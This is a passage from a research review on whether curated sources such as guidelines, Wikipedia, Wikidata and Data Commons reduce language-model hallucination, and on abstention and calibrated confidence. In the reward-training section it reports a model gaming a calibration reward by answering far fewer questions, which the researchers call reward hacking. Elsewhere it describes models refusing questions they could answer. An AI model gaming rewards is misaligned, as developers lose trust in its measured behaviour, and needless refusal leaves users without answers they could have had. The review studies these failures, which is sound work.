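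Refusals may also do harm, for example if a patient turns to a worse source. If each refusal loses half a point, the break-even penalty for a hallucination rises from 0.74 to 1.6 points. A better model without a source would raise it much more. If that model hallucinated on only 6 of the 62 questions, it would be preferable to the cautious chatbot unless each hallucination lost at least 5.7 points. The calculation also counts vague answers as good, and 35 of the six chatbots' 256 answers were vague.

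As a middle option, the chatbot could answer from the curated site where possible and otherwise give an unsourced answer with a clear warning. Nishisako and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Official statistics

Curated sources should help with numbers, which a model usually has to look up. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Google's Gemma models to Data Commons, a Google collection of more than 250 billion data points from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Google called the resulting models DataGemma.

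Researchers tested two methods on 101 questions. In one, the model writes its answer from memory but adds a request to Data Commons beside each number, and software displays the official figure next to the model's own. Where Data Commons returned a figure, the smaller model's number was right 5% of the time and the larger model's 17%. The official figure was right about 58% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but many wrong numbers still come with a respectable source. In 27% to 33% of cases, both figures were wrong, mainly because the software returned a related statistic instead of the one the sentence needed. The answer could therefore be false even when the Data Commons entry was correct. Data Commons also returned a figure for only about a quarter of the requests, most often because it lacked the data.

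In the other method, software fetches whole tables and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads them before answering. About 99% of the numbers in these answers were accurate, compared with 39% when Gemini had no tables. But the evaluators checked the numbers against the retrieved tables, so a number copied correctly from an unsuitable table would count as accurate.

The answers used Data Commons figures for only 24% to 29% of the questions. The models copied numbers well but were worse at drawing conclusions from them. In the two versions tested, the answers contained two or three wrong numbers but 23 and 29 faulty conclusions. Some answers left a country out of a top five, and another inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. A reader who checks a correct number against its source may then trust the faulty conclusion too.

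### Wikipedia and Wikidata

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) built *WikiChat*, a chatbot that uses Wikipedia in two ways. It searches for relevant passages and summarises them. It also has a language model write an answer from memory, splits that answer into separate claims, searches Wikipedia for evidence on each, and keeps only the claims that the evidence supports. It then writes a reply from what is left, or says that it isn't sure if nothing is left.

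In conversations with simulated users, 97.3% of its claims were accurate. It beat GPT-4 alone by only 3.9 percentage points on the most popular topics, but by 38.6 points on obscure ones and 51 on recent events, which happened after GPT-4's training. As in the German study, retrieval helped most on topics the model had the least information about.

Crowd workers judged each claim against passages from Wikipedia, which, according to the paper, "is assumed to be factual". A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention therefore counted against a chatbot. This could have made GPT-4 look worse on obscure topics, where Wikipedia's articles are often short. It hardly affected WikiChat, because WikiChat had already deleted such claims.

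A knowledge graph can help with questions that require several steps, such as naming the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash put 80 such questions to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Access to Wikidata raised the share of factual answers from 38.75% to 77.5% on their main automatic measure, from 32.5% to 60% on a second, and from 38.75% to 75% on a third. All three measures show a clear improvement, but the share of answers that were still wrong ranges from 22.5% to 40%, depending on the measure.

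Only 54 of 79 answers were faithful to the retrieved material, while 62 of 80 were factual by the main measure. If both measures were right, at least seven answers matched the reference without support from the retrieved material. The model probably used its own knowledge for those answers, although the method was supposed to prevent that.

The system's standard query also left out qualifiers and ranks, so it could return a deprecated value without any warning.

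### When the guideline didn't help

Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, expected a similar improvement in dentistry but didn't find one. Dental work can let bacteria into the blood and cause a dangerous heart infection, so dentists give antibiotics to patients at high risk. The researchers gave models the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline on this and asked them 28 true-or-false questions about it. For three of the models, they compared the results with those from an earlier study that asked the same questions without providing the guideline.

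GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without the guideline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it. When the prompt began by telling the model it was an experienced dentist, GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly better with the guideline, and Claude still did worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had already learned this well-known guideline in training, so retrieval could add little and might distract them. Much of the guideline's key information is also in tables, which are hard to search after software has split them into chunks. The researchers cite an experiment by Vishwanath and colleagues in which passages from a standard medical textbook changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%, which suggests that good material can lower accuracy when it isn't what the question needs.

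This is weak evidence that guidelines never help. With only 28 questions, each answer changes the score by 3.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a useful gain. The scoring also counted any expression of uncertainty as wrong, which may partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42% with the guideline, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The scores therefore don't show whether a model misread the guideline or honestly said it couldn't find the answer.

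*Re*, a letter about the study (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), adds that accuracy counts all errors equally. Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is much more dangerous than giving them to someone who doesn't need them. A retrieval system could therefore raise accuracy and still harm more patients, or the reverse.

Other results are mixed. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of seizures and asked where in the brain each seizure began. Before answering, the models saw three similar cases labeled with the correct region, and the software also varied the order of the listed regions. Six of the seven models scored higher with both changes. The gain was statistically clear for four models on one test but for only one model on another.

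### What the pooled estimates add

The most cited estimate in medicine comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright. According to Vollmer and colleagues, it found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

An odds ratio of 1.35 means that the odds of a right answer rise by 35%, not the number of right answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 2.03, which corresponds to 67%. A model that starts at 80% would reach 84%. On this estimate, the typical benefit is much smaller than the headline results for the German guideline or Wikidata.

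*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, found a larger difference. Language models alone ranked the correct disease first in 35.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% for systems with additional help. But this help could be retrieval, extra training or software that lets the model work in several steps, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The results also varied widely, mostly because of real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 99.6%), so the average is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

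A model can also be given this knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compared the two methods. The average hallucination score was 2.3 for the original model, 1.4 with retrieval, 1.3 with fine-tuning and 1.2 with both. The three modified versions didn't differ significantly from one another. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses. Retrieval helped consistently, while fine-tuning on medical text made little difference.

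The tasks were different, so these results don't necessarily conflict. But if fine-tuning on the right material reduces hallucination as much as retrieval does, the remaining case for retrieval is that readers can check the source and editors can correct it. Vollmer and colleagues similarly consider the ability to trace a recommendation to a dated guideline the lasting benefit, and expect the gain in accuracy to shrink as models improve.

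### Who wrote the answer key

A more basic problem with most of these experiments is that researchers take the correct answers from the same source that the model reads. The results therefore measure agreement with the curator and don't reveal the source's errors.

Suppose a model repeats the entries it finds faithfully 97% of the time. It will score 97% on a test whose answers come from the knowledge base. If 95% of the entries are true, only about 92% of its answers are true. If 80% of the entries are true, as might be the case for three-year-old guideline recommendations, about 78% of its answers are true. In that second case, a model that ignored the knowledge base and always answered correctly would score 80% on the test, lower than the first model's 97%.

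The German study is open to this objection. Its guideline dates from March 2021, and the paired test took place in July 2026. An answer that included a treatment approved between those dates could have been better than the guideline's and still received a lower score. Questions about the grade of a recommendation have no correct answer outside the guideline, so a model without it was bound to do badly on them.

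Vollmer and colleagues reply that they kept each model fixed to measure how much retrieval adds and which models benefit, not to show the unsurprising result that a model does better on questions about a guideline when it has that guideline. Their design shows that retrieval caused the improvement, but it doesn't address the objection that the improved answers may be no closer to the truth.

A better defence is that users often want agreement with the curator. A surgeon who asks what the guideline recommends needs the guideline's answer, even if it is mistaken. A guideline by 24 medical societies is also likely to be more accurate than a language model's memory, so agreement with it is good evidence that an answer is true. This defence is weaker for Wikipedia and weaker still for contested subjects, where curators may share a bias.

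Rewthamrongsris and colleagues also took their correct answers from the guideline that the models could read, and retrieval still didn't help significantly. This kind of test at least measures whether the search works and whether the model follows what it finds.

A stronger test takes its correct answers from outside the curated source. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) used 449 questions from the American College of Cardiology's self-assessment programme, which doctors use to prepare for the specialist exam. The models could consult 123 guideline and textbook documents, but the questions were not written from them.

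All 14 models improved with retrieval, nine of them significantly. DeepSeek R1, the best without it, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%. GPT-4o rose from 80.9% to 84.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.6% to 86.0%. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 32.6 points to reach 57.5%. Part of that gain had little to do with cardiology, since Llama stopped choosing answer A too often once it had passages to read.

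This is the best evidence here that retrieval makes answers more accurate, not just closer to one document. The exam and the source aren't fully independent, because the College also helps write American cardiology guidelines. But an exam can require a doctor to apply a recommendation to a patient, which a model can't do by copying a sentence.

| Study | What the model could read | Where the correct answers came from | Result with the source |
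|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | One guideline | The same guideline | Hallucination down from 42% to 4% |
| Rewthamrongsris and colleagues | One guideline | The same guideline | No significant change |
| Alsayyed and colleagues | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Mainly Wikipedia | Factual answers up from 39% to 78% |
| Nishisako and colleagues | A cancer centre's website | Clinicians, who also consulted the site and guidelines | GPT-4's hallucinations down from 23 to 0, but 40 refusals |
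| Tarabanis and colleagues | 123 guidelines and textbook documents | A separate bank of exam questions | Accuracy up by 1 to 33 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Similar cases | The results of brain surgery | Clear gain for one to four of seven models |

The tasks and models differ too much for the table to show how much a shared source inflates a result. The seizure study used the standard closest to an observable fact. Surgeons had operated on a region of the brain and the patient's seizures had stopped, so the region was probably the right one, regardless of any guideline.

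The curated source could give away the answer if it contained near-copies of the question. Yuan and colleagues tested a simple program, without a language model, that copied the region from the most similar case in the database. It scored 55.7 out of 100 on their main measure. Its score fell to 50.4 when they excluded cases with identical wording, and to 49.0 when they excluded cases from the same publication. Five to seven points therefore came from finding near-copies. Other researchers could easily run the same check to see how much of an improvement requires a language model.

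## Experiments on confidence and on admitting ignorance

The experiments so far mostly counted right answers. A curated source can raise that count and still make a model harder to trust, if the model stops admitting ignorance or becomes more certain of its wrong answers. To judge whether this happens, we need to know how often models guess without a source.

### Guessing without a source

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Software writes hard questions with short answers, using authoritative publications on subjects such as law, health and programming. The models get no documents and no tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The test then measures how often they answer wrongly anyway:

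hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Right answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate describes only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer.

The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still lists it as a test without tools. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Leading models therefore differ widely in restraint even without a knowledge base.

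Developers can change the rate quickly. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% on the newer version, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so it did not necessarily do worse than GPT-6 Astra.

A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is about 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra when it doesn't know the answer, but there are fewer such questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every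 question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

The rate also can't show whether a model ignored its uncertainty or had none. Only ignoring uncertainty is dishonest in the sense used here.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that know little but rarely guess may be good at using tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, got only 16% of the original questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. The suggestion assumes that a model that declines to answer when it has no source will also decline when its source lacks the answer.

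### Abstention after retrieval

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on that assumption, though its models are now two years old. It calls retrieved material sufficient if it contains enough to answer the question definitively. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer must be plausible and follow from the passages, but it need not be true, so a false entry can be sufficient.

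The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro did the labelling, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. It labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of 500 questions from Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts.

Three commercial models declined fewer questions once they had passages to read:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
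|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

GPT-4o declined to answer about as often with passages as without, but people who cite this study tend to mention only the two models whose rates dropped sharply. A drop isn't bad in itself, since a model given the answer should stop declining. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100% rate without passages is suspicious, because it could certainly have answered some of the questions. The prompt with passages told models to answer solely from the search results. If the prompt without passages had similar wording, Gemini was just following the instructions when it declined every question.

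Results for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 3 7B, are more informative because they separate right answers from wrong ones. The second set of questions, HotPotQA, draws on Wikipedia.

| Model and questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama, HotPotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
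| Mistral, Musique | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral, HotPotQA | 32% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

With retrieval, Llama declined about 23 fewer of every hundred Musique questions, and gave about 17 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. The share of its answers that were right rose from 12% to 42%. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, retrieval helps unless a wrong answer loses more than 16.8 / 6 = 2.8 points. A wrong answer might well be that harmful in medicine, but probably not in a pub quiz.

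Mistral gave fewer wrong answers with retrieval, and on HotPotQA it also declined to answer slightly more often. This is probably because it guessed so often without retrieval. Retrieval can turn a wrong guess into a right answer, but if it changes an abstention, the new answer may be wrong. Adding retrieval is therefore more likely to increase wrong answers in a cautious model. If this still holds, developers should check the current models with the lowest guessing rates most carefully after adding a knowledge base.

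The only large change in wrong answers is Mistral's fall of 16 points on HotPotQA. With 500 questions in each set, Llama's change on HotPotQA and Mistral's on Musique could easily be due to chance, and Llama's rise of 6 points is only a little larger than chance would often produce.

### Gemma's jump from 10% to 66%

In the most repeated result from this research, Gemma, a small Google model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The figures come from Rashtchian and Juan's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), a post on Google's research blog.

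The two percentages probably cover different sets of questions. The 66.1% covers only questions with insufficient passages, which are likely to be harder than average, while the 10.2% seems to cover all the questions. The post doesn't name the question set, but the arithmetic fits Musique, where 277 of the 500 questions had insufficient passages. Gemma would have answered 183 of the 277 wrongly, which is 66.1%, and 51 of the 500, which is 10.2%. No whole number of questions out of 277 rounds to 10.2%.

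If so, retrieval still looks bad in a fairer comparison. The 183 wrong answers are 36.6% of all 500 questions, so even if Gemma made no mistakes on the other 223, its share of wrong answers more than tripled. "From 10% to at least 36.6%" would be a better summary than "from 10% to 66%".

### More confident when wrong

Abstaining is the crudest way for a model to express doubt. It can also answer and state how confident it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this stated confidence in models that use tools. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a model far smaller than those in commercial assistants, in three setups: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful behaviour.

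The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python code interpreter for mathematics. For each setup, the researchers recorded the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three. Because these questions are the same each time, a change in confidence can't come from the model missing different questions.

| Questions | From memory | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
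|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% right, 0.879 confident when wrong | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Search nearly tripled accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. It also made the model more confident on questions where searching hadn't helped. In mathematics, code made the model less confident.

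The searches apparently ran on Wikipedia, although Xuan and colleagues describe the tool as web search. Their main experiments used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the trained searcher's accuracy in those experiments is identical to the figures in the table. The result is therefore more relevant to curated knowledge bases than the term "web search" suggests.

Search alone explains only part of the rise. On Natural Questions, telling the model to search raised its confidence in wrong answers by 0.022, and training it to search raised it by another 0.047. The study didn't include a model trained the same way without search, so it can't show how much of the second increase came from the training itself. But training with code lowered confidence, so rewarding right answers doesn't raise confidence with every tool.

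Higher confidence in wrong answers also doesn't mean that calibration got worse overall. Answering from memory, the model was right 15.5% of the time on Natural Questions with confidence of roughly 0.88, a gap of about 0.72. The trained searcher's expected calibration error was 0.528. Its confidence rose, but its accuracy rose more. On HotpotQA, a similar estimate gives a gap of about 0.67 from memory, compared with a measured error of 0.699 after training. So search seems to have improved overall calibration on Natural Questions and left it about the same on HotpotQA, while making the remaining mistakes harder to spot on both.

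OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 test of facts that are hard to find on the web, gave a similar result with a larger model. Letting GPT-4o browse raised its accuracy from 0.6% to 1.9% and its calibration error from 69% to 82%. Because nearly all of its answers were wrong, the calibration error was roughly its average stated confidence, so browsing made the model more confident but only slightly more accurate.

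### Why searching might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search engine almost always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat searching as enough of a check, or mistake a passage for evidence because it shares words with the question.

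This is plausible, but the mathematics results also allow a simpler explanation, that the untrained model may have become less confident because it kept producing broken programs. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.2% to 4.4% when it used code.

They also blame noise in the retrieved text, but one of their later tests fits that explanation poorly. They connected the trained searcher to a commercial web search service and gave it SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions. It answered 76% correctly, compared with 35% when it searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Even if it had claimed complete certainty about every answer, its calibration error with web search would have been 0.24, compared with the 0.61 it had with Wikipedia.

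The noisier source left a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because it contained more of the answers, so coverage seems to matter more than noise for overall calibration. Some of the advantage may be artificial, since the questions are public and the search service could have found pages that listed the answers. The comparison also doesn't show how confident the model was on the questions it still got wrong.

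### Which kind of tool is a database query?

Xuan and colleagues group RAG with web search. They group SQL, the standard database query language, with code, because running a query gives a definite and repeatable result. They didn't test RAG or SQL. SPARQL is the equivalent of SQL for knowledge graphs such as Wikidata, so their classification implies that querying Wikidata should make a model less overconfident.

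That seems right for queries that fail. A syntax error produces an error message. If the software picks the album *Elvis Presley* instead of the singer and requests a date of birth, the result is empty, and a good model will try again. A passage about the album would give no such warning.

A successful query is more like a search than a calculation. Code that multiplies 17 by 23 computes the answer, but a query for Rome's population returns whatever an editor entered. Getting a result shows that the query was well formed, but not that the entry is true. An empty result can mean that the model used the wrong identifier or that nobody has recorded the fact, and these two cases call for different replies.

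One would therefore expect database queries to lower a model's confidence when they fail and raise it when they return a value. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same facts once in text passages and once through database queries, then comparing its confidence on the questions it answers wrongly in both cases.

### Useful confidence, needless refusals

A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful. *BrowseConf* (2025) studied open models that carry out long web searches and found that they were much more accurate when they reported high confidence, while their low-confidence answers were almost never right. Software can therefore make a model search again until its confidence is high enough.

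Xuan and colleagues report a similar case with Qwen3-4B, another small model. Before any calibration training, it answered the SimpleQA-verified questions by searching the 2018 Wikipedia. Its calibration error was 0.287, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 87% of the time. Software could use its confidence to rank its answers quite well, even though the percentages were misleading. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer higher confidence only 70% of the time, so this ability varies a great deal between models.

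Retrieval can also make models too cautious. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2026), by Zhou and colleagues, found that models given only irrelevant passages tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models answered wrongly instead of declining. The difference may lie in the passages. A model may refuse when the passages are clearly about a different subject, and be more likely to answer when they are about the right subject but lack the crucial fact.

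Needless refusal is also a failure of honesty, though a milder one. If a model would correctly answer "1901" without any passages, it misrepresents what it has reason to believe when it says it doesn't know.

Some questions have no answer, such as who won an election that never took place. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. The models declined more readily when the retrieved material contained evidence that the question had no answer. This supports the case for storing informative negative statements in knowledge bases, because a search can return such a statement but not a missing entry.

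### Withholding doubtful answers

Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose too many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. The models could answer some of these questions without the passages, and some questions offered only two options. In other cases the passage supplied a fact the model needed, and the model worked out the rest. One question was about who originally voiced the character in the series to which a certain video game belongs. The passage included the fact that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model had to work out that the game was part of the Mickey Mouse series.

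If half of all questions have insufficient passages, declining them all would lose between 18 and 31 right answers per hundred questions.

Joren and colleagues therefore treat insufficiency as one warning sign among others. Their software estimates the chance that an answer is wrong from the model's stated confidence and a label s, which is 1 for sufficient passages and 0 for insufficient ones:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × s))

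The software learns the three weights from questions with known answers. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the software withholds any answer whose estimated risk exceeds it. A hospital could choose a stricter threshold than a trivia app without retraining the language model.

Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Gains were largest on HotPotQA, exceeding 10% for Gemma at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, the label did not help Gemma, and the software gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so confidence alone identified most of the detectable errors.

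Another drawback of the method, besides the withheld answers, is that a second model with 24 billion parameters has to read the passages and judge whether they are sufficient. For open models, the software also estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers and prompting the model five times to judge whether an answer was right. For commercial models, where that would be expensive, it prompted the model once for the two most likely answers and their probabilities.

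The language model still writes the doubtful answer, and other software hides it. Users are better off, but the model itself is no more honest, since it is no more likely to express uncertainty when the filter is absent.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to change the models themselves. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 2,000 examples, each with a question, passages and the right answer. In two variants, they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the passages were insufficient. These are the results on Musique, all with retrieval:

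| Training | Llama: right, declined, wrong | Mistral: right, declined, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6%, 53.6%, 26.8% | 28.8%, 11.8%, 59.4% |
| Right answers only | 29.2%, 31.4%, 39.4% | 31.4%, 0%, 68.6% |
| "I don't know" at random | 26.8%, 37.2%, 36.0% | 23.0%, 1.2%, 75.8% |
| "I don't know" where insufficient | 25.0%, 38.8%, 36.2% | 23.0%, 2.2%, 74.8% |

After training on right answers alone, Llama answered 10 more questions per hundred correctly and 13 more incorrectly, and Mistral no longer abstained at all. This is probably because many of the training passages didn't contain the answer, so the models learned to give answers they couldn't find in the text.

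Training on examples of "I don't know" hardly helped. It made Llama somewhat more cautious than training on right answers alone did, but Llama still declined to answer much less often than before any training. Mistral gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than it did with no training.

By contrast, the reward-based training of Qwen3-8B described earlier did produce sensible abstention. The experiments differ in several ways, but it probably matters a lot that in fine-tuning, people or software decide which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", perhaps including some it could have answered. A reward depends on the model's own answers, so the model can learn which of its guesses tend to fail.

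### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Xuan and colleagues used rewards to improve calibration. Their model searches, answers and states its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest reward subtracts a Brier penalty, weighted by λ, from the reward for being right:

R = c − λ(q − c)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, q, equals p, the actual probability that its answer is right.

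The choice of λ matters because the model controls both its answer and its confidence. At λ = 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A serious attempt with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 20% earns only 0.04 on average, so the model gains little by trying hard questions. At λ = 1/3, the same attempt earns about 0.15.

To strengthen the incentive, they designed a separate rule for each outcome:

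R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right

R = −β₂q² if it is wrong

Any right answer now earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. This is less novel than it looks. If the two weights both equal β, the rule is the same as the first formula with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. If they differ, the model no longer does best by reporting its real chance. The best stated confidence is

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂)

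If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by claiming 67% confidence. Developers who use this reward should therefore keep the weights equal, or they will train in some of the overconfidence they want to remove.

Qwen2.5-3B gave these results on Natural Questions, again with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
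| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate rules | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With λ = 1, the model became almost perfectly calibrated but gave half as many correct answers, a loss that a comparison of calibration alone would not show. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what its developers wanted.

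The other two rewards cut the calibration error by more than 40% without reducing accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, the separate rules lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three question sets. The improvement also carried over to questions unlike those in training. On SimpleQA-verified, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.610 to 0.192. Scaling down the original model's confidence reduced it only to 0.583.

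That still leaves a large gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.303 at 45.5% accuracy means that the model's confidence averages about 75%, while less than half of its answers are right. Its AUROC of 0.70 is at the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found too low for efficient abstention. All three models in these experiments had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the much larger models in commercial assistants would benefit.

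### Judging the passages and scoring the graph

Noise-aware training teaches a model to assess its sources before it states its confidence. Developers train the model on a mixture of helpful, irrelevant and contradictory passages. *NAACL* (2026) studied this approach and reported lower calibration error on questions like those in training, with a smaller improvement on other questions. The method should help most when the passages visibly disagree. It offers less protection if every passage contains the same error, or if someone has deliberately planted an error.

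Knowledge graphs allow a different approach, because a system that searches a graph can score several candidate answers. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate. The developer runs the system on n questions with known answers and records how poorly it scored the right answer each time. For a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest of these penalties, where

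k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. For a new question, the system returns the set of all candidates whose penalty is no higher than the cut-off. On average, at least 90% of these sets will contain the right answer if the new questions resemble the old ones. In *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Ni and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that reason over knowledge graphs.

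The drawback is longer lists of answers. A reply that lists two possible birthplaces is honest and useful. If it lists twenty, it is still honest but no longer useful. Questions with several steps make the lists longer still. If a system must get three steps right and each one fails 10% of the time, the whole chain could fail up to 30% of the time. To keep the total at 10%, the system has to limit failures to about 3.3% at each step, which means accepting more candidates at every step.

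If the developer takes the known answers from the graph itself, the guarantee covers only agreement with the graph's editors, as with the answer keys discussed earlier.

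## Experiments with false, outdated and slanted sources

A model that retrieves a false entry can repeat it, reject it or flag a possible error to the user. Tests on real collections rarely show which happens, because nobody knows in advance which entries are false. Some researchers therefore alter the retrieved material and see how the answers change.

### Three ways to falsify a search result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how fast their answers change. The answers to 147 never change, those to 127 change slowly and those to 144 change fast. The models could search the web without limit. Before the results reached the models, another program rewrote every passage relevant to the answer so that it supported a false one. The passages came from the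 open web, but a knowledge base would deliver text to the model in much the same form.

Each question had three false values, which the researchers tested separately:

| False value | Example, for Germany's chancellor | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: once correct, or easy to confuse with the right answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Unrelated: the right answer to another question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
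| Invented: a made-up name or an absurd number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

The adoption rate is how often a model repeated the false value after receiving it. The override rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without searching.

Models were much better at spotting the error when a source gave a number as the chancellor's name than when it gave the name of a person who doesn't exist. Most errors in a real knowledge base are probably plausible, such as listing a former mayor as the current one or confusing someone with a namesake, so the 68% figure is the most relevant here.

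Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted plausible values best, with an adoption rate of 41% and an override rate of 21%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rates, 83% and 76%. Yang and colleagues also tested four larger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 of the questions. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible values and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Each model answered each question only once, so the rates are very uncertain (Sonnet 5's true override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%). They are too uncertain to rank the four models, but none of the models came close to resisting every falsehood.

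### How much of this is a mistake?

Models should often follow a source that contradicts their memory, since that is the point of retrieval. Without searching, the 14 models got 55% of answers right on average. Six of them averaged 94% when they searched and got unaltered results. If 5% of a knowledge base's entries are false and a model repeats 68% of those, it will repeat a falsehood on 3.4% of the questions for which it finds an entry. If it ignored the base, it would get about 45% of its answers wrong.

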